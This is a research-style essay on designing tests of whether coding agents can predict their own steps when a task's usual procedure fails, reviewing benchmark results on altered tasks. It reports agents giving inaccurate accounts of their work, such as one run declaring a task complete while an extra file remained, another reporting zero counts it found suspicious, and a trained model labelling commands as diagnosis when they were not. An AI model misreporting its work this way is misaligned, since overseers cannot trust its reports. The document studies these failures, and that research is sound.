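Singh and colleagues built AGNI to study how agents recover from surprises, so their rules forbid the instruction, documentation and comments from hinting at the change. The comment at the top of the date parser would break that rule. Without a hint, an agent facing the blocked nohup command would correctly predict that it will use nohup, because it would try nohup first and learn of the problem from the error. Anyone building a prediction test therefore has to add a hint that the agent can find before it answers, and then repeat the acceptance tests.

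The test also needs direct evidence that a generic predictor misses the divergence step. Showing that the old solution fails does not show what people or models expect. The designer should ask the generic predictor the question many times, without the cue, and count how often it names the step that the altered task requires. On the ordinary version, the same predictor should usually name the usual step. If it is unsure on both versions, the change has not overturned any expectation.

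Eight questions, the number of attempts AGNI makes at each task, would be too few. If the predictor misses every time in n independent attempts, the highest hit rate p that is still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For eight misses, the limit p is about 0.31. At that hit rate, the likelihood ratio of 14 for the template edit would fall to just over 2. It takes 59 misses in a row to bring the limit below 5%. The designer can run fewer trials of each task by pooling similar tasks, but will learn less about each one.

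Singh and colleagues accept any legitimate recovery, which suits their purpose, but a step prediction is also hard to score when several different steps would work. In the date-parser project, the agent could edit the template, fix the generator program so that it writes correct code, or take the generator out of the build and repair the file in src/ by hand. The last route includes the edit that the generic predictor expects.

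*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) analyses a task in which the agent creates folders and files. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 29 of 30 runs by calling one tool for folders and another for files. In the remaining run, it tried to do everything with a general-purpose Python tool and failed. Used correctly, Python could have done the whole job at once, so a designer would have been wrong to treat using the folder and file tools as the only correct procedure.

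The designer can sample successful traces to list the routes, then close some of them. The follow-up tasks in *RepoMirage* do this by naming the files that the agent may change, and a checker confirms that it has changed no others. This works well for measuring success but badly for measuring prediction, because a list of permitted files can reveal the answer. It is better to put the restriction in the grader, or to make the unwanted route fail for an ordinary reason. In the date-parser project, the tests could run on a fresh build that always uses the official build configuration, so removing the generator from the agent's copy would have no effect.

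If several routes remain, the scorer can group them into one category. For example, "The agent will change the template or the generator" covers two routes and still excludes the usual edit. A broader category is easier to predict correctly by chance, so the designer has to score the generic predictor again with the same grouping.

### Models that have learned the variants

A procedure is unusual only relative to what a model has learned. If developers train a model on many projects with generated source files, checking for a generator becomes part of its usual procedure for bug fixes. Singh and colleagues produced 4,000 altered tasks for training, and models trained on them did better on unseen altered tasks. This training makes the models more useful, but it also makes such tasks less informative about prediction, because the generic predictor is likely to improve too.

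Changes fixed in advance are especially easy to learn. *RepoMirage* tests a short hint that describes the paper's changes in general terms, applies to every project, and doesn't identify the relevant file in any of them. With the hint, GPT-5's success rate at repairing a broken chain of imports rose from 11.11% to 81.94%. A model that had learned the same pattern in training could presumably do as well without the hint. The altered files are also easy to recognize, since the names of the intermediate files all begin with "proxy_" and those of the data files with "dependency_".

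One remedy is to write fresh variants for each test. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) describes a random sampler that renames a project's variables and functions, restructures its control flow and inserts code that never runs, all without changing what the code does. Because each variant is different, a model can't rely on its memory of a particular altered project. But the sampler changes only how the code looks. If every fresh copy of the date-parser project still has a generator and a template, a model that has learned to look for generators will succeed on all of them.

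Fresh variants therefore need new mechanisms as well as new names. AGNI can supply these because it looks for a different assumption in every task. However, the prompt that defines a valid change also lists ten example patterns, such as missing tools and misleading copies of files, and AGNI's output may be biased towards them. Singh and colleagues kept their evaluation tasks separate from their training tasks but altered both with the same pipeline, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the changes that pipeline tends to make. A stricter split would hold back entire kinds of change, for instance by training a model on altered permissions and missing tools, then testing it on changed encodings. Singh and colleagues could make such a split using the mechanism labels that a language model already gives each task.

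Designers cannot see everything a model trained on, so the generic predictor is also the best available way to detect that a variant has become familiar. Designers should measure the predictor's hit rate on the divergence step again for every new model, and retire the variant if the rate rises.

### Models that expect tricks

A model may also learn from altered tasks that test environments often contain traps. It could then predict an unusual step whenever something looks odd, without working out what the oddity means. The ordinary half of a matched pair doesn't guard against this. The ordinary date-parser project, for example, has no comment about a generator, so a suspicious agent would have no reason to mention templates there and would give the right answer in both versions.

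The remedy is to add decoys, tasks that look odd but need the usual procedure. In a decoy version of the date-parser project, the parser file has the same comment marking it as generated, and the template is still there. But the project no longer has the generator or any reference to one in its build configuration, so the correct step is to edit the file in src/. The table shows which edit each kind of agent would predict.

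| Version | Comment about a generator | Generator in the build | Edit that works | Agent that recites | Agent that expects tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | no | src/ | src/ | src/ |
| Atypical | yes | yes | template | src/ | template |
| Decoy | yes | no | src/ | src/ | template |

Only an agent that reads and understands the build configuration would name the working edit in all three versions. An agent that expects tricks might predict a template edit on the decoy and then make it. That prediction is correct under the definition used for step predictions, even though the agent fails the task. But it shows that the agent was responding only to the comment, so its identical answer on the atypical version provides little evidence about planning.

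AGNI's tests of the reference solutions work for decoys if the designer turns them around. In the decoy environment, which can be written D, the old solution has to succeed and the adapted one has to fail:

G(S, D) = 1 and G(S′, D) = 0

The second condition matters because an agent that took the unusual route and still succeeded would have made no mistake. A test should also contain as many decoys as atypical tasks, so that an odd-looking project is equally likely to need either procedure and the agent can't tell which from its oddness alone.

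The rewritten projects in *A Jagged Frontier* could serve as simple decoys, since they look strange but the usual way of fixing the bug should still work. But the rewriting made agents less reliable even though it changed nothing of substance, and which models were affected most depended on the harness. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models in one harness and the most fragile in another. An agent may therefore fail on a decoy because the odd code confuses it, not because it suspects a trick. Its prediction can help separate the two explanations, since a confused agent may well predict the usual edit and then get it wrong, while a suspicious one predicts the unusual edit.

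Some evidence suggests that current agents are not very suspicious of tricks. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in standard test environments where the usual procedure still worked. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of terminal tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but interacted with it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used it in fewer than 7%. The researchers conclude that agents lack curiosity about unexpected information, though some agents may have avoided the command because using it looked like cheating. Either way, the agents mostly kept to the usual procedure when they saw something strange, which is the opposite of what agents expecting a trick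 would do. Training on altered tasks could make agents more suspicious.

Realistic changes also give an agent less reason to suspect a test. Singh and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausibly each altered condition could arise in practice. The average over 345 evaluation pairs was 3.77, and 249 pairs scored 4 or 5. AGNI does not use these ratings to accept or reject tasks, but a designer could. One of its changes stops Python's package installer from searching the public index, which a company might do for security. A fake nohup script that refuses to run a server is harder to explain. GPT-5.5 also invented the changes, so it would be useful to have human system administrators rate them too.

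A single design can check for both learned variants and suspicion. The experimenter uses published variants and newly written ones with the same structure, and presents each kind both with and without a warning that some tasks in the test have unusual procedures. If an agent names the template edit on published variants but not on new ones, it is probably remembering them. If it does so only when warned, the warning is supplying part of the answer. Giving the warning before ordinary tasks and decoys provides a further check, because an agent that then starts to predict unusual steps is responding to the warning rather than to evidence in the project. Each combination needs several tasks. With only one published variant and one new one, the new one might be harder, and the experimenter would mistake the difference in difficulty for a sign of memory.

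## What the agent can know when it makes the prediction

Suppose an agent predicts that it will edit the date parser in src/. It then opens the file, reads the comment about the generator, and edits the template instead. Its prediction was false because it did not know the file had this comment, though it may have known how it responds to such comments.

### Choices and responses

Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, separate the choices a coding agent makes from the responses of its environment. With one action and one response before the step in question, this separation gives

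P(a₂ | h) = Σ P_agent(a₁ | h) · P_env(o | h, a₁) · P_agent(a₂ | h, a₁, o)

Here h is the history, which contains the task and everything the agent has written and seen so far. The sum runs over every possible next action a₁ and every possible result o. The three factors are, in order, the probability that the agent takes action a₁, the probability that the environment then returns o, and the probability that the agent takes step a₂ after seeing o. Predicting a later step requires summing over another action and result for each additional step in between.

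The uncertainty in the middle factor comes from the agent not knowing which project it is in, since opening a particular file in a particular project nearly always returns the same text. Ge and colleagues therefore average the response over all the hidden states of the project that fit the history.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent always opens the parser file first. If it sees a comment about a generator, it edits the template 80% of the time, and otherwise it never does. Before opening the file, it reasonably estimates that 5% of projects have such a comment. The probability of a template edit is then 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0, or 4%, so the agent should predict an edit in src/. In the atypical project, that prediction will be false 80% of the time, even though the agent has made no mistake about itself or about projects in general.

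### Where the designer puts the cue

The simplest place for the cue is the task description. The bug report could mention that a program writes the files in src/ at every build. The agent then has all it needs to predict a template edit, and if it predicts an edit in src/, it has failed to use a fact it was given. The designer should state the fact but not the conclusion, because a bug report that says "edit the template" gives away the answer.

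The cue can also be something the agent has to find, like the comment at the top of the parser file. The result then depends on when the experimenter asks for the prediction. An agent that answers before opening any file can do no better than the 4% estimate above. To test whether the agent uses the cue, the experimenter can let it read files without changing them and then ask for the prediction. Some agents will still miss the comment, so the experimenter should search each trace for the comment's text and report separately on the runs in which the agent saw it. Those runs may come disproportionately from thorough agents, so the experimenter should also report how many there were.

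Agents could learn a lot by inspecting the project first. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a program that checks a coding agent's proposed action against the project before the action runs, for instance to confirm that a file or package exists. In a preliminary study of 4,398 traces, recovering from invalid actions took a median of three extra steps. On 2,508 test actions, 94% of the program's warnings were correct, but its F1 score of 0.817, which combines precision with coverage, implies that it missed a little over a quarter of the invalid actions. Such a check would not help with the date parser. The file in src/ exists and the agent can edit it, so the edit is valid, and it fails to fix the bug only because of what the build does later.

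Finally, the cue may appear only after a step fails. Suppose the designer removes the comment and moves the generator into a build tool that the agent cannot inspect. The agent edits src/, runs the tests and finds the old bug again, because the build has replaced its edit. Until then, it has no reason to look for a template. Ge and colleagues describe a similar surprise in a real project, where an agent tried to discard its edit with a standard Git command, found that Git's index of the project's files was corrupt, and spent its last five steps repairing it.

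### Why no planner can foresee a late cue

If the cue appears only after a failure, the ordinary and atypical date-parser projects look identical to the agent when it makes its prediction. Suppose the experimenter asks which file the agent's final, working edit will change, and suppose the agent does find the working edit in both versions. Let q be the probability that it answers "the template". Because the history is the same in both versions, q must be the same too. The agent's accuracy is then q on the atypical version and 1 − q on the ordinary one, and the average is

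(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1/2

Better planning can change q but not the average, so a high score on the atypical versions alone would show only that the agent often guesses "the template" or that it remembers the project.

The agent can still predict its first edit. "I will edit src/ first" is likely to be true in both versions, but a generic predictor would make the same prediction. A more cautious agent might predict that it will make a trivial change, run the build, and see whether the change survives. That plan is sensible and the trace can confirm it, but the agent has only predicted how it will look for the cue, not where it will make the repair.

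### Two fair questions

One fair way to test an agent on a late cue is to ask for a conditional prediction, such as "If the build overwrites my edit, I will look for the program that generates the file." The condition specifies the response o, so the agent has to estimate only the last factor in the formula, P_agent(a₂ | h, a₁, o), and doesn't need to know whether the overwrite will happen.

The condition never comes true in the ordinary version, so the experimenter can score this prediction only on the atypical one. The agent can also learn from the question that an overwrite is possible. It may then check for a generator before editing anything, in which case the condition does not come true in the atypical version either. One remedy is to ask about several possible results, such as passing tests, an import error, a missing package and a vanished edit, of which at most one will happen.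 Another is to ask one copy of the agent the question and give the task to a second copy that has not seen it.

The other fair question comes after the surprise, when the build has overwritten the agent's edit. The experimenter pauses the agent and asks what it will do next. The agent now has the real output, which may contain more information than the imagined one. For instance, if the build log includes the template's name, the question is much easier to answer.

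Both questions include the cue, so the generic predictor has it too. Most programmers who learned that a build had overwritten their edit would look for whatever wrote the file. If a generic predictor predicted this step 60% of the time and a planning agent 90% (again, invented numbers), the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, compared with 14 for predicting the template edit from a cue the agent had to notice. Late-cue tasks are therefore better for studying how agents respond to surprises than for separating planning from recitation.

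A second bug in the same project would be a harder test. An agent that has learned from the overwrite should predict that it will go straight to the template this time, while a generic predictor that has seen only the new bug report should still predict src/. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, argues that current agents vary how they sample from a fixed distribution instead of updating a predictive model from what they encounter, which is a reason to expect failures. It proposes that a curious agent should keep such a model throughout a task and use it to choose actions. A wrong prediction on the second bug would fit this account, but it could also mean that the agent had lost track of the first episode in a long trace.

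### How well agents predict responses

An agent that has to foresee its own steps without a complete cue needs some ability to predict its environment. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to predict what an environment returns after a given action, using single predictions without tool calls. They then ran the model as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and checked its written reasoning for explicit predictions of what would happen next. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the real response in meaning. Accuracy rose from 69.9% before training to 78.3% after.

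In one case, a wrong prediction about the environment changed an agent's steps. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail program Postfix was rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the agent predicted that Postfix would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, so it kept adjusting routing settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that Postfix would check the recipient first, and it changed the setting that controls the check.

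The accuracy figures cover only turns in which the model wrote a prediction. If the trained model made predictions on easier turns, or made fewer risky ones, its accuracy could rise without any better understanding of the environment. There is also no baseline for comparison, and because many terminal commands succeed, always predicting "this will work" may score well. The agent also solved more tasks after the training, 39.55% instead of 33.25%. The researchers attribute this to better prediction, but the training could have improved prediction and task success independently.

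Even an agent that predicted each response with 78.3% accuracy would get five in a row right only about 29% of the time, if its errors were independent. It could predict its own steps more accurately than this, because different responses often lead to the same next step. For example, it may open the same file whichever of two error messages it gets.

Ge and colleagues asked for forecasts at every step instead of relying on the model to produce them unprompted. Before each action, their agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation and forecasts whether the check it is about to run will pass, fail or give no result, and whether the command will exit without an error. It also either marks the forecast as one to trust or abstains. A program compares the forecast with the real result, so no judge has to decide whether two descriptions agree.

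Their opening example is also a date-parsing bug. The obvious fix changes what the parsing function returns, which makes the failing test pass but breaks other code that calls the function. An agent that predicts this breakage can choose a safer fix before editing the file. It can find the cue by reading the calling code first.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 44% correct forecasts to 69% during training. Those figures cover only steps where a check passed or failed. Such steps made up 13.1% of the example traces used for the first stage of training. The two comparison agents, one with no forecasts and one with only a memory of past steps, show how forecasting relates to success on tasks, but neither makes forecasts, so they provide no baseline for judging the 69%.

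The example traces give a rough idea of how accurate a constant prediction would be. They contain 26,751 steps labelled as a pass and 15,925 labelled as a failure, including about 12,500 final submissions that the accuracy figures leave out. If all the submissions are labelled as passes, as seems likely in a collection of successful runs, always predicting failure would be right on about 53% of the remaining steps. The agent was right less often than that at the start of reinforcement learning. By the end it probably did better, although its own runs may have had a different mix of passes and failures.

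A stronger baseline would use the usual order of a bug fix, predicting "fail" before the first edit and "pass" after it. In one of the sample traces, the agent writes a script to reproduce the bug, runs it before making any repair, and predicts a failure. Anyone who knows what such a script is for would predict the same. This baseline might come close to 69%, but Ge and colleagues do not report testing one like it.

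The agent's trust marks say less about its confidence than they seem to. During training, a correct trusted forecast usually earns 0.05 points, a wrong one costs 0.0625 and abstaining costs 0.02. For a forecast that is right with probability p, trusting beats abstaining when

0.05p − 0.0625(1 − p) > −0.02

This holds for any p above about 38%, so an agent that maximized its points would trust many forecasts it expected to be wrong. An experimenter who wants to know how sure an agent is should ask it for a probability.

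Ge and colleagues also show mathematically why predicting a response requires some knowledge of one's own next choice. Let c be everything the agent has written and seen before the forecast, q the probabilities it assigns to each outcome y, and p the true probabilities. Averaged over the actions a that the agent might take, the forecast's error is

E[KL(p(y | h, a) ‖ q(y | c))] = KL(p(y | c) ‖ q(y | c)) + I(a; y | c)

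KL measures the extra surprise from using the forecast's probabilities instead of the true ones. The first term on the right is error that better forecasting could remove. The last term is the amount of information that the choice of action gives about the outcome, which Ge and colleagues call "the cost of predicting before acting". Suppose the agent is equally likely to edit the template or src/, and the tests will pass if it edits the template and fail if it edits src/. Even with complete knowledge of the project, its best forecast is 50% for each result, and the last term is one bit. If the agent has already decided in its reasoning to edit the template, the last term is zero.

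A separate model can also supply the knowledge of the environment. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict the results of machine-learning experiments before anyone runs them, and the model's predictions match the real runs more often when its confidence is higher. Accurate predictions of the environment's responses are therefore weak evidence that an agent knows its own behavior. Neither ANTE nor Qwen-AgentWorld scored whether the agent could predict which action it would choose.

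### Cues that agents see and do not use

A cue may not affect what an agent does, even when the agent sees it. When Engländer and colleagues planted solutions in SWE-bench Verified, agents came across the solution file in 53.4% to 98.2% of runs, depending on the model, but read or ran it in only 5.9% to 17.4%.

GLM-4.7 classified the runs in which two of the agents saw a solution and did not use it. It read the agents' reasoning from the three turns after each sighting and found no run in which an agent rejected the solution as a possible trap. In AppWorld, at most 0.7% of these runs contained a stated preference for solving the task independently, which makes it less likely that the agents often avoided the solution because it looked like cheating. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-bench Verified, the agents' reasoning never mentioned the solution. However, an agent can have reasons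 that it does not write down. GLM-4.7 was also one of the two agents it classified, but the researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in each.

Engländer and colleagues also varied how OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b received the solution on Terminal-Bench. The table shows how many tasks the agent solved and, where there was a solution file, how often it used the file.

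| What the agent received | Runs using the file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | – | 44.5% |
| A solution file to find | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| A file to find, with a request to reflect when it appeared | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| The solution's text in its first reasoning step | – | 61.7% |
| The solution's text in the task | – | 76.3% |
| An instruction in the task to find and run the file | 95.0% | 81.7% |

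The agent could evidently follow a solution when the task contained one, so most of its failures with the file were not due to a lack of ability. For the date parser, this suggests that an agent will use a cue more often when it is in the bug report than when it is in a comment. Asking the agent to reflect raised its use of the file by 16 percentage points, even though the request did not name the file. Asking about its next steps could have a similar effect, so the experimenter also needs runs without that question.

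Making a cue more conspicuous may not help. On SWE-bench Verified, agents used the solution file 7.0% of the time when its filename labeled it as the solution to this specific task, to be read first, compared with 8.4% when it was just called "SOLUTION.sh". On Terminal-Bench, use fell from 37.1% to 19.6% when the agent had to decrypt the file using a hint. The date-parser cue may also take more than one step, since the agent has to connect a comment with a build configuration and then find the right template.

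Reasoning effort and tools also affected how often the agent used the solution. In Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution, it used the solution 17.7% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 45.7% at the highest. On SWE-bench Verified, giving it a dedicated editing tool raised its success rate from 46.9% to 50.9% but lowered its use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3%. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing instead of examining its surroundings. An experimenter who asks for predictions under one setting and records actions under another could mistake the effect of the changed setting for poor self-prediction.

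These rates may not carry over to atypical-procedure tasks. An agent can ignore a planted solution and still finish the task in the usual way, but it will lose its repair if it ignores the comment about the generator. On the other hand, a file labelled as the solution is much easier to interpret than a comment. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may pay more attention to what they find.

An agent can also predict its step correctly while ignoring the cue in both its prediction and its edit. Suppose it reads the comment, predicts that it will edit src/, and does so. Another agent might notice the comment when the experimenter asks, predict a template edit, and then edit src/ out of habit. This agent used the cue to make its prediction, but the prediction was wrong. To tell these agents apart, the experimenter has to record whether the cue appeared in the trace before the question, which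 file the agent named, and which file it edited first.

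## What agents do when the usual procedure fails

The accuracy of a step prediction depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the forecast, so a stereotyped prediction is correct when the agent persists with the usual procedure. Suppose an agent works on 100 copies of the atypical date-parser project, with the comment about the generator in view. It edits the file in src/ first in 60 copies and the template first in the other 40. A generic predictor that always answers "src/" will be right 60 times. If the agent always predicts "the template", it will be right only 40 times, even though it made better use of the comment.

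### Four combinations of prediction and action

An agent can predict the usual step or the atypical one, and then take either. The table shows the four results for the date parser.

| Agent predicts | Agent edits first | Prediction | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| src/ | src/ | correct | It recited the usual procedure and followed it, or it knew its own habit |
| src/ | template | false | It used the cue only after it had answered |
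| template | src/ | false | It used the cue in its answer but not in its work |
| template | template | correct | It used the cue both times |

The first row is the hardest to interpret. An agent that never noticed the comment leaves the same record as one that knows it tends to ignore such comments. The ordinary version of the project doesn't help tell them apart, because both agents would predict an edit in src/ and then make it in that version too.

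In the second row, the prediction was reasonable if the agent had not yet seen the comment. If the comment was already in the trace, the agent failed to use it when predicting but used it later when acting.

The agent in the third row may have slipped back into habit, or it may have edited src/ on purpose to see whether the build really overwrites the file. If it was testing the build, it will probably run it straight away and look at the file again.

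The fourth row is the best evidence that the agent used the details of the project, provided that it also gets the decoys right.

Experimenters don't have to ask an agent for predictions to measure how often it takes the usual step, and nearly all the published evidence comes from measurements that didn't include predictions.

### Seven models on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on matched pairs of ordinary and altered tasks from their pipeline, AGNI. The pipeline made 140 pairs from the large terminal-task collection Endless Terminals, 118 from the benchmark TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted every task five times in the same harness, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on the ordinary tasks, then on the altered ones.

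| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
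| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in all three sets. The average drop was 30.7 percentage points on Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.

Success on ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of success on altered ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the ordinary versions but fell more than 12 points behind both on the altered versions. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reversed order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 83% of its ordinary success rate, GPT-5.4-mini kept 66%, and GPT-OSS-120B kept 37%.

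The size of the drop depends partly on how Singh and colleagues chose the tasks. They deliberately mixed changes that made tasks slightly, moderately and much harder, so the averages don't estimate how often a real change would make an agent fail. GPT-5.5 may also have had an advantage, because it built the tasks and the pipeline kept only those that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once. These models are no longer the newest, and the version of GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026.

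### More reasoning and more information

More reasoning helped some models on the altered Endless Terminals tasks. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 22.2% to 35.3%. But GPT-OSS-120B also improved on the ordinary tasks, so the gap between its success rates on ordinary and altered tasks shrank only from 52.8 to 48.9 percentage points. Kimi-2.6 did best on altered tasks at medium effort (74.7%) and dropped to 70.8% at high effort.

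Singh and colleagues also tried telling the agents about the change. In this disclosed version, the instruction states exactly what is different but doesn't say what to do about it. They measure the benefit as the fraction of lost performance that the agent recovers:

recovery = (P_disclosed − P_altered) / (P_ordinary − P_altered)

Each P is a success rate. On Endless Terminals, recovery averaged 71.7%, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across the models. So agents' inability to carry out an adapted procedure did not cause most of the drop. The remaining 28.3% reflects how hard the task is to complete even when the agent knows what has changed.

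This result does not prove that agents are reciting the usual procedure. AGNI hides the change, so even an agent that plans carefully will often begin with the usual step. The important behavior is what the agent does after the environment gives it evidence that something is wrong.

### From recognizing a problem to revising the procedure

GPT-5.5 labeled the stages that each agent reached in the traces from the altered Endless Terminals tasks. An agent *recognizes* the change when it treats some evidence of the change as unexpected. It *diagnoses* the change when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response, and it *revises* its procedure when it gets past the obstacle with a new method.

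GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change almost equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 then reached a diagnosis in 78.5% of runs and a revision in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 usually recognized the change, so missing the evidence cannot explain most of its disadvantage.

The comparison has two weaknesses. GPT-5.5 judged its own traces as well as the other models', and it had access to each run's outcome, which might have made it more likely to find a diagnosis in the successful runs. GPT-5.5 also ran at high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 ran with reasoning turned off. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without it and handled the changes well.

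The same labels show how often agents retried a failed method, either unchanged or with superficial changes. The table's middle column gives the probability that one such retry was directly followed by another, and the last column gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished immediately after a failed or incomplete step.

| Model | Runs with a retry | Retry followed by another | Finished after a failed or incomplete step |
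|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 50% | 20% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1% | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.4% | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 40% | 21% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7% | 45% | 16% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.1% | 35% | 31% |

GPT-5.4-mini rarely retried a failed method, but when it did, it retried again about half the time. Kimi-2.6 retried slightly more often and almost always switched to a different method afterwards. A generic prediction that the agent will repeat the usual step would therefore be much more accurate for some models than for others, and more accurate after a first retry than before it.

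In the task with the blocked nohup command, one run of GPT-5.4-mini kept trying to launch the server with nohup despite the errors, while another read the log and launched the server without nohup. In the log-counting task, a run of GPT-5.5 noticed that its counts of zero looked suspicious, but it repeated the search with grep and reported the zeros anyway.

Other agents left the usual procedure but took the wrong steps. GPT-OSS-120B had to create one configuration file for each of three software releases, from a table in which the header line appeared twice. Its script treated the second header as a fourth release and created an extra file. In one run, the model attributed the extra file to a blank line, tried to delete a file that did not exist, saw that there were still four files, and declared the task complete.

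In another task, GPT-5.5 had to build a login service in Java, but an environment setting pointed the program to a missing database file. In one run, the model started the finished program, found the error and fixed it. In another, it checked only that the program file existed, so it missed the error.

### What training changes

Singh and colleagues used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to measure the benefit of training on altered tasks. They trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. They also tried ECHO, which adds training to predict the terminal's output. The table shows results for the 8B model on Endless Terminals pairs not seen in training. The last column is the success rate on altered tasks divided by the rate on ordinary tasks.

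| Training | Ordinary | Altered | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| GRPO, half altered tasks, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO, half altered tasks, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |

GRPO training on ordinary tasks raised the model's success rate by more than half on both the ordinary and altered versions. The gap between the versions grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the model kept the same share of its ordinary-task success when the task was altered, so the wider gap is not evidence that it relied more on the usual procedure. ECHO kept a larger share, also without training on altered tasks. This is consistent with the idea that predicting the environment helps an agent adapt, but it does not isolate prediction as the cause.

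Replacing half of the ordinary training tasks with altered ones helped much more. Also showing the model the ordinary version of each altered task (paired training) made little difference. The benefit carried over to TB-Lite, although the 8B model still solved only 5.0% of altered tasks there after paired training, compared with 2.7% after ordinary training. For the 14B model, paired training raised success on the altered Endless Terminals tasks from 24.6% to 35.5%.

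In a further experiment, the 8B model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels and paired tasks raised its success on altered tasks to 37.9%. Singh and colleagues then also rewarded the model for trying new fixes after a failure if it had labelled them as diagnosis or revision. The model used those labels within two commands after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its success on altered tasks fell to 25.1% and its share of failed commands rose from 17.0% to 41.2%. A model that labels a command as diagnosis therefore may not have diagnosed the failure.

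### The Einstellung effect

A familiar method can get in the way of a better one, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, from the German word for attitude. In the classic demonstration, Abraham Luchins (1942) asked people to measure out a given amount of water using three jars of different sizes. After solving a series of problems with the same method, people kept using that method on problems that had a much shorter solution.

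The problems below come from *Mind the Trap*, a later study that adapted Luchins's task. The practised method is to fill jar B, then pour from it into jar A once and jar C twice.

| Problem | A | B | C | Goal | Practised method (B − A − 2C) | Short method (A − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

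Both methods solve the critical problem, though the short one is quicker. The long method gives the wrong amount on the extinction problem, which makes that problem the closer parallel to an atypical-procedure task. People who have practised the long method take longer to solve such problems or fail altogether, according to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a study of how people drift away from instructions. Even people who are looking for a different solution keep starting with the wrong element. An agent does something similar when it predicts a template edit and then opens the file in src/.

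*The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* points out that the habit can form during the experiment or long before it. A language model's habit can similarly come from the earlier part of the trace or from training. Singh and colleagues' tasks mostly test habits from training. To test a habit that forms during the work, an experimenter has to let one method succeed for a while and then change the environment.

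An early attempt to find the effect in language models was inconclusive. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) gave three models sums with a shortcut, either alone or after sums that required the long method. GPT-4o solved 33% of the shortcut problems alone and 66% after the long-method ones, the opposite of what a harmful habit would produce. But each condition had only six problems, so the difference was two answers.

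### When a reliable tool stops working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested habits that agents form while they work. The design follows the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Ye's agents handled a series of scheduling requests with three groups of tools. All the tools did the same job, but only one group worked at any time. The others returned only a failure message, and the tools' descriptions didn't show which group was working.

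Group A worked for the first 15 requests, and then group B worked instead. After request 40, Ye saved the session and continued it in three ways. In the first continuation A worked again, in the second C worked for the first time, and in the third B kept working. Because all three shared the same history, the third shows how often the agent would have missed the working group without a change. Ye repeated the split after request 65, for a total of 90 requests, and ran the whole design 16 times per model.

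The table shows the percentage of requests that the agents completed after the first split.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
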